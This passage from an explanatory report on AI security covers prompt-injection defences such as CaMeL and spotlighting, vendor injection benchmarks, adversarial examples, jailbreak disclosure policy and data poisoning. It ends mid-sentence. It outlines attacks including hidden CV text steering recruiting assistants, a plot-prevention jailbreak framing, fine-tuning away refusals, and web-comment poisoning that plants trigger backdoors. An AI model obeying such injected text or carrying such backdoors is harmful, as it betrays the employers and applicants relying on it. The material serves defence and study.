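Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by their source, so that the employer's request takes priority over anything in a CV. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96%. Against defences of this type, their trained attacker mostly imitated the operator's instructions, which the models had been trained to obey. They compare the result with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones. Training worked better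 there when developers generated new attacks throughout the process, but only against the kinds of attack they had included.

Marking changes the text rather than the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes putting delimiters around untrusted text, inserting a special mark throughout it, or encoding it. The separation that Roy and colleagues applied to CVs is also a form of marking.

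Marking untrusted text may work by disrupting hostile instructions rather than by showing the model where the untrusted text is. Google tested a version for its Gemini models that inserted a marker into emails after every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of hostile phrases, which made the model less likely to follow them. The researchers expected the defence to work poorly in some languages. Two defences in Nasr and colleagues' tests, spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, stopped nearly all the fixed attacks but very few of the adapted ones. Human competitors found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repeating the request.

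*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. The test results fit this conjecture but cannot prove it, because they cover only particular defences on particular models, several of which developers have since replaced.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes obey hostile text, and to build the surrounding software so that little harm follows. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

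They describe six ways of building agents that come closer to this. The most restrictive has the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results, so nothing it fetches can influence it. Another has the model commit to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. If a manager asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email one named person. Malicious text in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still alter what the email says.

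CV screening is one of their worked examples. In the simplest design, a single model reads the recruiter's question and all the CVs together, so one applicant's hidden text can disparage the others as well as promote him. A safer design gives each CV to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and can return only a score, or fixed items such as years of experience. Ordinary software then ranks the results. An applicant can still inflate his own entry, as he could by writing a more impressive CV, but he can't directly affect anyone else's score or make the assistant send an email.

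Recruiters may also want a written comparison of the best candidates, which is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that one model write a template from the job advertisement, with blanks for facts such as years of experience, while isolated copies fill in the blanks from the CVs. Hidden text could still falsify a number, but showing the recruiter the passage each number came from would help her catch this.

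David C relays a simpler rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job applicant may not browse the database or send mail as the company, so the assistant should be unable to do either while it reads the applicant's CV. This is the same fix that Hardy's compiler needed, but it is applied to the whole system because nobody can apply it inside the model.

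### How CaMeL separates control from data

The most discussed design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it as an improvement on a scheme he proposed two years earlier. In both designs, a privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads that text instead.

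Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to invite the latest applicant to an interview. Under Willison's original scheme, the privileged model uses the quarantined model to find the email address in the CV, but receives only a label standing for the address. It then sends the software a command to email the invitation to the address behind that label. Text hidden in the CV can't change these steps, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. If a confidential document is attached to the invitation, the attacker receives it.

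CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each piece of information came from. The privileged model writes the task as a short program that fetches the CV, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the invitation. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one step at a time. Because the address came from a CV, the interpreter labels it, and anything later computed from it, as untrusted. Before sending the invitation, the interpreter checks the employer's policy, which might allow addresses that applicants have registered on the site and require the recruiter to approve any others.

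This gives the assistant's actions much of the protection that a parameterised query gives a database, because the program is complete before any model reads the CV. It does very little to protect the assistant's judgements, because if the recruiter asks for a score, the quarantined model still has to read the CV to produce one, and hidden text can influence the score.

Willison likes the design partly because it doesn't depend on another model to catch attacks. In his view, a filter that stops 99% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. He is concerned that somebody has to write and update the policies, and that users who get constant approval requests may start to click yes without reading them.

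### The cost in completed tasks

In independent tests, CaMeL is very secure, but agents complete far fewer tasks with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

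All three papers come from groups promoting competing designs, and the *SecureClaw* comparison required adapting CaMeL's code to fit the test, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the three groups worked separately and all found a large loss. The design also gives a reason to expect one, because an agent that plans everything in advance has trouble when its next step depends on what it reads.

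The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each click can have many outcomes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to such agents and finds that most of the expense comes from the long plans needed to cover every possibility. Model fees for 17 tasks were $5.40, and adding a second check on web page contents raised them to $11.57.

CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe an injected instruction that tries to reveal whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email only if the balance is high, because the decision to send depends on a secret. But an attacker can write the program so that it skips changing some other value when the balance is high. CaMeL labels values only when the program changes them, so the unchanged value has no label, and the program can use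 it to decide whether to send the email. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent on a mathematically verified foundation, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off, which suggests that much of CaMeL's loss in task completion is avoidable.

Less strict designs interfere less with ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which limits an agent to the tools that the user's request calls for, and ROPE, which allows a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace the detail back to the user. Neither reduced the share of tasks completed by more than seven percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time in any category of task. Some of these researchers helped develop ROPE, but none worked on Progent. *SecureClaw* also found that Progent completed as many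 ordinary tasks as the SecureClaw system, though 20 more attacks succeeded against Progent.

### What developers reported in 2026

Models themselves have become harder to hijack, at least according to the tests their developers publish. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces its July 2026 results on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for a model released in February, from a different set of tests. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded at least once within the number of attempts allowed.

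| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 |
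| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 16.5% in 15 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 20.0% in 15 |

In September, Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

In the February results, prompt injection never succeeded against the model when it was writing code, but succeeded more than three-quarters of the time when the same model operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts. An employer therefore needs an attack success rate for the kind of work its own assistant does. The number of attempts matters just as much, since an attacker who can automate them can easily make more than 15.

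The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in a web browser, a great improvement on earlier models. But if the true success rate were 2%, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successes about 7% of the time, so the result can't rule out a rate of 1% or 2% with much confidence. It also covers only the attacks that Gray Swan's and Anthropic's testers thought of.

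Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, so independent tests of the same models would be stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues provide a little support. They found that the standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older Anthropic model, with no defence installed. They take this as a warning to people who test defences, because any filter would look excellent if the attack seldom worked on the model anyway.

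### Permanent but perhaps tolerable

These improvements are consistent with David C's claim, since he never said that attacks would stay easy, but they weaken the pessimism that people often attach to it. The success rate fell by more than half between two consecutive models and could fall much further, so the remaining risk could become very small even if it is permanent.

A finding by Ma and colleagues suggests that part of the risk will persist however good the models become. They sorted users' requests by how much outside text determines what the agent does. If a user asks the agent to change an address and supplies the new one, outside text determines nothing. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the file determines the amount and the payee. If the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the list determines the actions themselves. With PIGuard installed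 on GPT-4o-mini, adapted attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time on requests of the first kind and 54.2% on requests of the third.

In the to-do list case, the user has asked the agent to take instructions from a document. An attacker who can edit the list doesn't need to disguise anything, because the malicious entry is the same kind of text as the legitimate ones. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whose entries to act on, as would a human assistant with the same list.

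Human employees can be confused too. A fraudster can persuade a recruiter to send him a file, and no training can rule that out. Employers limit the damage by restricting what any one recruiter can do and requiring a second signature for large payments. Organisations can likewise work with an AI deputy they cannot fully trust if they restrict its powers accordingly. The comparison is imperfect because thousands of employers may run the same model, and a text that fools it at one may fool it at many others.

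This is quite feasible for the recruiting assistant. If an isolated copy of the model scores each CV, and a person reads the shortlisted CVs and sends the emails, a successful injection gains the applicant an undeserved interview. This is unfair to whoever lost the place, but a recruiter can notice and correct it. If the assistant can search the whole database and send email unsupervised, a single successful injection could expose every applicant's file. A 2% success rate might be acceptable in the first case, but accepting it in the second would be reckless. David C also recommends keeping logs of what the model reads and does, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones can reveal the attack.

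SQL injection has had a complete fix for most of its existence. According to David C, attacks still peaked around 2010, more than ten years after they were first described, because few database-backed websites had dealt with the risk. Better defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as companies add language models to most of their software, this time without a complete fix.

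The risk is hardest to defend as tolerable for a general-purpose agent, which reads anything, uses any tool and decides its next step as it goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that such agents can offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and all the designs in their paper give up some generality to gain security. An employer can accept that loss much more easily in a tool that only screens CVs than in an assistant sold on the promise that it can do whatever a recruiter asks.

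## Why flaws in trained models are hard to fix and to report

When a recruitment website crashes on names longer than 100 characters, an engineer can trace the crash to a missing length check, add the check, and enter the same long name again to confirm the fix. Everyone who installs the new version is safe from that flaw, and nothing else on the site needs to change.

A recruiting assistant that gives an absurdly high score to one weak CV is hard to repair. The score comes from billions of weights, nearly all of which also affect the scores of other CVs, and no programmer can look up what each weight does. An engineer can change weights until this CV gets a sensible score, but she can't easily tell what else she has changed.

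### No line of code to correct

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that AI differs from other software in the kinds of work people give it, its unpredictable behaviour, and its opacity.

Developers use AI most for jobs that ordinary programs do badly, such as recognising objects or translating text. Nobody can write down exact rules for these jobs, so there is often no specification for judging whether an output is wrong. It is clear when a program breaks a 100-character limit, but if a model is instructed to score an applicant fairly and gives 62 points, people can disagree about whether the score is a fault.

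Models also succeed and fail in ways their developers don't predict. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with common software flaws, which tend to come from isolated mistakes such as a missing check or an incorrect permission. A model's failure may come from a few items of training data whose effect appears only much later, in rare circumstances that no tester thought to try.

Even after someone has seen a model fail, the cause is hard to find because the model is opaque. Researchers can sometimes interpret parts of a model's internals, but mostly they infer what it does from its inputs and outputs. Conventional software can be opaque too, for instance to a company that buys a program without its source code, but the vendor can usually read that code. A model's developer has all the weights and still may not know why the model failed.

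### A worked adversarial example

Adversarial examples show how a flaw can be spread across a whole model. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose it classifies a 1,000-pixel photograph as a stop sign if the score is above zero and as a speed limit sign if it is below. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. One photograph of a stop sign has a score of 0.5.

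Now let every pixel change by at most 0.1. If w is the list of weights, x the photograph and η the list of changes, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the changes move the score by w·η. A change of 0.1 in one pixel moves it by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

If dirt on the lens or electrical noise changes the pixels at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The sum of n random steps of equal size is typically about √n times the size of one step. Here that is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, far too little to make a score of 0.5 negative.

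An attacker who knows the weights can make every change count. He darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each one that has a negative weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general result. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a largest permitted change of ε, the attacker can move the score by

ε × m × n = 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.0

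The score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier labels the image a speed limit sign. No pixel has changed more than it might by chance, but the attacker has moved the score about 32 times as far as random changes typically would. That ratio is √n, so it grows with the number of pixels and is over 300 for a picture with 100,000 pixels.

No single weight is faulty and could be corrected, because each one contributes only a thousandth of a point to the attack and also helps the classifier recognise signs. Testing with random noise wouldn't reveal the problem, because random changes almost never line up with the weights.

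### Where neural networks differ

A neural network passes its input through many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The effect of one pixel therefore depends on the others, and the attacker can't read off a single list of weights. Instead he calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, the measure of error used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues set the changes to

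η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ lists its slope with respect to each pixel. Training uses similar slopes to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while the attack adjusts the picture so that the loss rises.

This gives the attacker's best move exactly for a linear classifier and approximately for a neural network, though the approximation is often good enough. In one of the 2014 experiments, it made a network misclassify 87% of a set of small photographs, with an average confidence of almost 97% in the wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are built from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this the generally accepted explanation but offered another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*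 that researchers have still struggled to fully understand why such weaknesses exist.

A large enough network has a theoretical advantage over a linear classifier because it can represent a function that stays constant around each training example and still gives different answers for different examples. But nothing in ordinary training favors such a function.

The calculation also works less well on language models. An attacker can't change a word by 0.1, so the slopes are a poor guide to which words to try. Rando and colleagues note that people are still better than automated searches at finding words that work, so a defender can't rely on a program to find the worst case before an attacker does.

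### Retraining as a repair

The main fix for adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, the training program alters examples to fool the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered examples right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that this usually takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, because the program typically makes ten rounds of changes to each image before the model trains on it.

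Adversarial training works to a degree. In the 2014 experiments, it cut one network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training the network on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, roughly as expected from the linear calculation. The adversarially trained network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of about 81%.

Progress since then has been slow, even on CIFAR-10, a test that researchers call a toy problem. The model must sort tiny colour photographs into ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. In the standard version, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack in 2024, which was then a record. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computing power, and that reaching human-level performance with existing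 methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

Part of the shortfall comes from the test. In a small study, people also scored only about 90%, because roughly one attacked image in ten no longer matched its label. If such an image is labeled "horse" and a model calls it a deer, the model might be right. So 90% is a fairer target than 100%, and the best models are still well below it.

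*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. It compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinarily trained models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ranking classifies 75.28% of attacked images correctly, only slightly more than the 2024 record. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5% right.

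Comparing with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss, because that model may have a better design as well as easier training. When Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, the average loss fell from 12 percentage points to 7.6. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it was 8.5 points. About half of all the design comparisons are approximate, and the ranking's newest models date from 2024, so a better method may exist outside it. Still, only two models did better than the ordinary models they were matched with, each by less than half a point.

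Retraining a model to fix one flaw affects everything the model does. A software patch can also break things, but an engineer who adds a length check to a web form doesn't expect it to start rejecting short names. If a supplier retrained a recruiting assistant to resist an attack, the employer using it would have to assume that honest applicants' scores had also changed, and would need to repeat any earlier audit for bias.

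Reported repairs have also tended not to last. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers broke more than 50 defences from leading machine learning conferences by adapting their attacks. It predicts that outsiders will check defences for language models less often because the tests cost so much. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences later that year, but they needed large amounts of computing power, which somewhat supports the point about cost.

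### Confirming that a repair has worked

An engineer who fixes a crashing website needs only one test to confirm the fix. But a language model's software usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can trigger a flaw in one test and not in the next, even if nothing has been fixed.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) conclude in *AVISE* that testers have to run each test more than once under the same conditions. They tried 25 versions of one jailbreak on nine recent models. In this attack, the user describes a plot that somebody else is supposedly planning and asks for help preventing it, hoping that the model will explain how the plot would work. The attack worked to some degree on all nine models. Another model judged the answers and was right 92% of the time, which means about two wrong verdicts in every 25.

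Checking that a jailbreak has been fixed can take many attempts. A jailbreak that works one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, so someone who tried it ten times after a repair might wrongly report that the repair worked. To be 95% confident that the jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, she would need to see about 300 failures in a row, and that would test only one wording of it.

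Rando and colleagues point out that developers often update hosted models, which run on the developers' own servers, without announcing it. If a jailbreak stops working, the outside researcher who reported it may not know whether the developer retrained the model, added a filter or blocked the exact wording of her prompt.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If they later discover a flaw, they can publish a better version, but the old copies remain on other people's computers. Sinha and colleagues conclude that nobody can mitigate vulnerabilities in a model after its open release.

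A flaw in a downloaded model is hard to fix mainly when the person who holds the copy is the attacker. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use for years, but their users generally want the patch because the flaw endangers them. An employer who uses a downloaded model to screen CVs will likewise want to replace it with a version that resists hidden text. But someone who downloaded a model to get instructions for a weapon will keep the version that provides them.

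An attacker with access to a model's weights can also change them. A modest amount of further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse, and researchers have tried to build models that resist this. Rando and colleagues consider such models harder to build than defenses against ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker can alter both the input and the model. They report that such attacks have already broken many recent proposals.

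### Spectre, internet routing and the word "unpatchable"

Sinha and colleagues call many AI flaws "unpatchable", meaning that no fix is known. They point out that people in conventional security have long had to cope with such flaws too.

Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its fast memory, and a hostile program can deduce secrets from them by timing later operations. Processors get much of their speed from this guessing, so manufacturers can't simply remove it.

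Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. The original design did not verify these announcements, so a network could attract traffic meant for another, by mistake or on purpose. Engineers have devised checks, but a check protects traffic fully only if networks worldwide adopt it, and the protocol is too entrenched to replace.

According to Sinha and colleagues, the industry responds in both cases by patching specific known exploits, making attacks harder and putting other defences around the weak component. AI developers can do the same. The comparison therefore suggests that AI flaws resemble problems security staff have dealt with before.

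The comparison with Spectre and internet routing has limits. Engineers can explain how Spectre works, what would stop it and which processors it affects. They also know what a safer routing system would look like, and the obstacle is getting it adopted. But nobody knows how to build a language model that resists every jailbreak, even from scratch and regardless of cost. Nor can anyone list all the inputs that would defeat an existing model.

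Calling a whole AI system "unpatchable" is also misleading. The developers of the code editor Cursor patched a flaw that let injected text run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, without having to make the model immune to injected text. The word describes a model's general susceptibility to manipulation much better than it describes any particular way that susceptibility can lead to harm.

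Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems, unlike internet routing, were not yet tied to insecure designs that everyone depended on, so the industry could still settle on safer ones. Each company that builds its products around an agent with broad powers makes that a little harder.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to pick a particular lock. The developer trained the chatbot to refuse, so the prompt defeats a protection. But the researcher hasn't seen anyone else's data or gained access to the developer's computers, and the chatbot works as before for everyone else.

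Tuovinen and Halunen found no consensus on what an AI vulnerability is, and they use the case of a user getting round a model's safeguards to show why. One view is that the weakness in the safeguards is a vulnerability. Another is that a general-purpose model is by nature open to both good and bad uses and its safeguards are arbitrary limits on what it can do, so the user has merely used the product in a way its maker disliked.

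A very broad definition avoids the argument but includes almost everything. The AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, defines a vulnerability as "a high-level evidence of an AI failure mode". Its entries include ChatGPT's failure to follow instructions about which words to use, which seems to have little to do with security. Tuovinen and Halunen are cautious about dismissing even this, because whether someone can exploit a failure depends on where the model is used. For example, failing to leave out a forbidden word could be serious in a program that removes names from medical records, even though it is harmless in a poem.

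Other specialists look only at the result. To them, a command that leaks customers' data has exploited a vulnerability, whether it worked on a database or a language model. This test works well for prompt injection. The lock-picking prompt does not count as an exploit under this test, because it leaks no confidential information and stops nothing from working. It would count only if security also protected the developer's rules about content, which is roughly how NIST's separate category of misuse treats them.

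The word "harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who types in a harmful passage and asks a model to repeat it. The output is harmful text, but the user has learned nothing from it. Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if the answer is useless. A developer who receives a hundred jailbreak reports may therefore have very few that matter, and sorting them takes human judgement.

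A working definition of a vulnerability can start from who could exploit the weakness and against whom. Hidden text that makes a recruiting assistant send out other applicants' files is clearly a vulnerability. A jailbreak that affects only the user's own conversation is a weakness in a safeguard, and its importance depends on what the user can do with the answer. A method that reliably extracted instructions for a biological weapon would deserve a faster response than most software bugs, whether or not it was called a vulnerability.

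### What gets a CVE number

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. Vendors, researchers and customers can use the number to confirm they are discussing the same flaw, and security staff can use it to check whether they have installed the fix. The programme's rules cover weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also cover conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy, which leaves some room for argument about whether jailbreaks qualify.

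Flaws in the software around a model fit well in the CVE catalogue. Microsoft, for example, assigned the number CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, an attack that could have used an email to extract internal documents from Copilot. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that recognises more than 75 AI components, such as the programs that run models on a server, and checks their versions against over 1,400 rules about known flaws. Even these flaws are harder to identify than those in older software, because some AI projects number their versions irregularly. A scanner designed for versions such as 2.3 and 2.4 may misjudge a build called b7824.

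The same scanner can't look up whether a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues treat that as a statistical question of how often manipulation succeeds and which kinds work. A catalogue entry normally names a product, the affected versions and, if possible, the version that fixes the flaw. A catalogue can record very little about a jailbreak that works 8% of the time on a hosted model and may stop working after the next unannounced update. For a model with published weights, the entry can identify the affected version exactly, but there may never be a fixed version to list.

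Sinha and colleagues suggest borrowing the distinction that security already makes between types of flaw and particular flaws. CVE lists particular flaws, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types, such as a missing length check. Prompt injection would count as a type, which may have no complete fix, and each product in which it does damage would get its own CVE entry. This suits EchoLeak, but is less helpful for a jailbreak that works on many companies' models at once, because the general weakness and the particular flaw are hard to separate.

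### What 264 vendors tell researchers to report

A researcher who finds a flaw usually looks for the vendor's disclosure policy, which explains what to report, how to report it, and what the vendor will do in return. A vendor that pays for reports has a bug bounty.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors, drawn from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. For each vendor, they searched the main bug bounty platforms, the company's website and the standard file in which websites list a security contact. They found 168 documents, but only 48 mentioned AI flaws. They analysed the relevant passages in these 48, along with earlier versions going back to 2018.

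About 36% of the vendors had no public way to report a flaw of any kind, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a reporting policy but offered no payment, and about 8% gave little more than an address. Only 18% mentioned AI. The table shows how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
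| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are too small for the exact proportions to mean much, but the pattern is clear enough. Vendors readily accept flaws they can describe in the traditional terms of data and permissions, but are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes.

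The vendors' reasons largely match the technical difficulties. Eight said that such reports showed too little effect on security, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that the results weren't reproducible. Two, including OpenAI, said patching wasn't possible. Google argued that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely might be infeasible. Anthropic, by contrast, built a bounty around universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

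Only 33 bug bounty programs published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same pay scale as for other software, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaw.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that say how to handle AI reports, 115 that have a policy but don't mention them, and 103 that either exclude them or have no channel at all. Vendors in the second group may still fix AI flaws. Cursor's policy didn't mention them, but the company patched the one described above. The sample favours vendors large enough for Gartner to list, and it stops in August 2025, when policies were changing quickly.

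### Who receives the report

Eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed reports of AI problems to a separate form or address outside their bug bounty programs and did not pay for them. Piao and colleagues wonder which department reads these reports. A software engineer can fix a missing check, but other people retrain the model, and they may have no procedure for handling outside reports.

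For many products, it is unclear which company should receive a report of a flaw. If hidden text in a CV can control a recruiting assistant, the researcher who finds this could write to the employer, the firm that sells the assistant or the developer of the model inside it. The seller can restrict what the assistant may do, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the researcher often can't tell who the developer is. Piao and colleagues recommend that sellers either pass such reports on to the developer or say which models they use and where to report flaws in them.

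Reporting a flaw to every affected company doesn't guarantee that they will fix it. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier team that found that a single imperceptible change in how text was encoded could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. The team told the companies but got little response, and most didn't fix the flaw at the time.

### The researcher's legal position

Testing someone else's system can look much like attacking it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A vendor can also close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms of service.

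Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from Section 1201 on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption has protected good-faith security research since 2015. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for another for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI.

The Librarian refused the proposed exemption. The Copyright Office took the concerns seriously but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the platforms' control over their own services, and that an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't remove them. This is persuasive for closed accounts, since no copyright exemption obliges a company to keep a customer. But the refusal means that the definition of a vulnerability still has legal consequences. Someone who gets past a safeguard to find out whether the model marks down women has a weaker claim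 to the existing exemption than someone who shows that hidden text can steal applicants' files, which is plainly security research.

Companies can offer some protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, under which companies agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised.

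Vague or broad rules can make these promises less useful. Some policies ask researchers to obey "all applicable laws" without naming any, so researchers must work out for themselves what is legal. One forbids any action that could harm the vendor's language models, although a tester may not know what an input will do until she has tried it. A safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who tests a recruiting assistant with the seller's permission still has no promise from the employer whose applicants' files it holds, or from the developer whose model it runs on.

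## Attacks through training data and downloaded models

An employer that installs a recruiting assistant relies on the work of many people it has never dealt with. Strangers wrote the web pages in the model's training data, outside developers maintain the libraries that run it, and the seller may have downloaded the model from a public repository. An attacker who tampers with any of these can compromise the assistant before the employer switches it on.

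A language model consists of weights and the code that uses them to generate answers, and an attacker can tamper with either, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Malicious code in a model's files is malware, which security staff have dealt with for decades. Malicious behaviour in the weights is harder to find because the weights are only numbers, and the malicious ones look like any others. An attacker can introduce this behaviour by poisoning the training data. If the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger appears, it has a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) dates the first backdoor hidden in a neural network to 2013.

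### From a web page to a trigger

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Much of the text used comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages from the public web. Suppose an attacker wants future recruiting assistants to favour any CV containing a certain odd phrase. He publishes many pages in which the phrase comes just before lavish praise of a job candidate. A crawler copies some of these pages, some of the copies get past the developer's filters, and training adjusts the model's weights so that praise is more likely to follow the phrase. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and sells it. A year later, an applicant puts the phrase in his CV. The phrase doesn't have to contain an instruction, so software that looks for hidden instructions is unlikely to catch it.

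An attacker must first get their pages into the training data. Most earlier research assumed this was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, looked for ways to do it.

Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When the domain behind an address expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. An attacker could also tamper with the official copies of Wikipedia, because the program that made them visited articles in a predictable order. If he edited an article just before its turn, the copy would keep his text even after Wikipedia's editors removed it, which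 they usually do within minutes. The researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route open to almost anyone, the comments under articles and blog posts. They simulated the attack by replacing real comments in saved copies of web pages. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and the developer's filters kept 5.5% of the pages that remained. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

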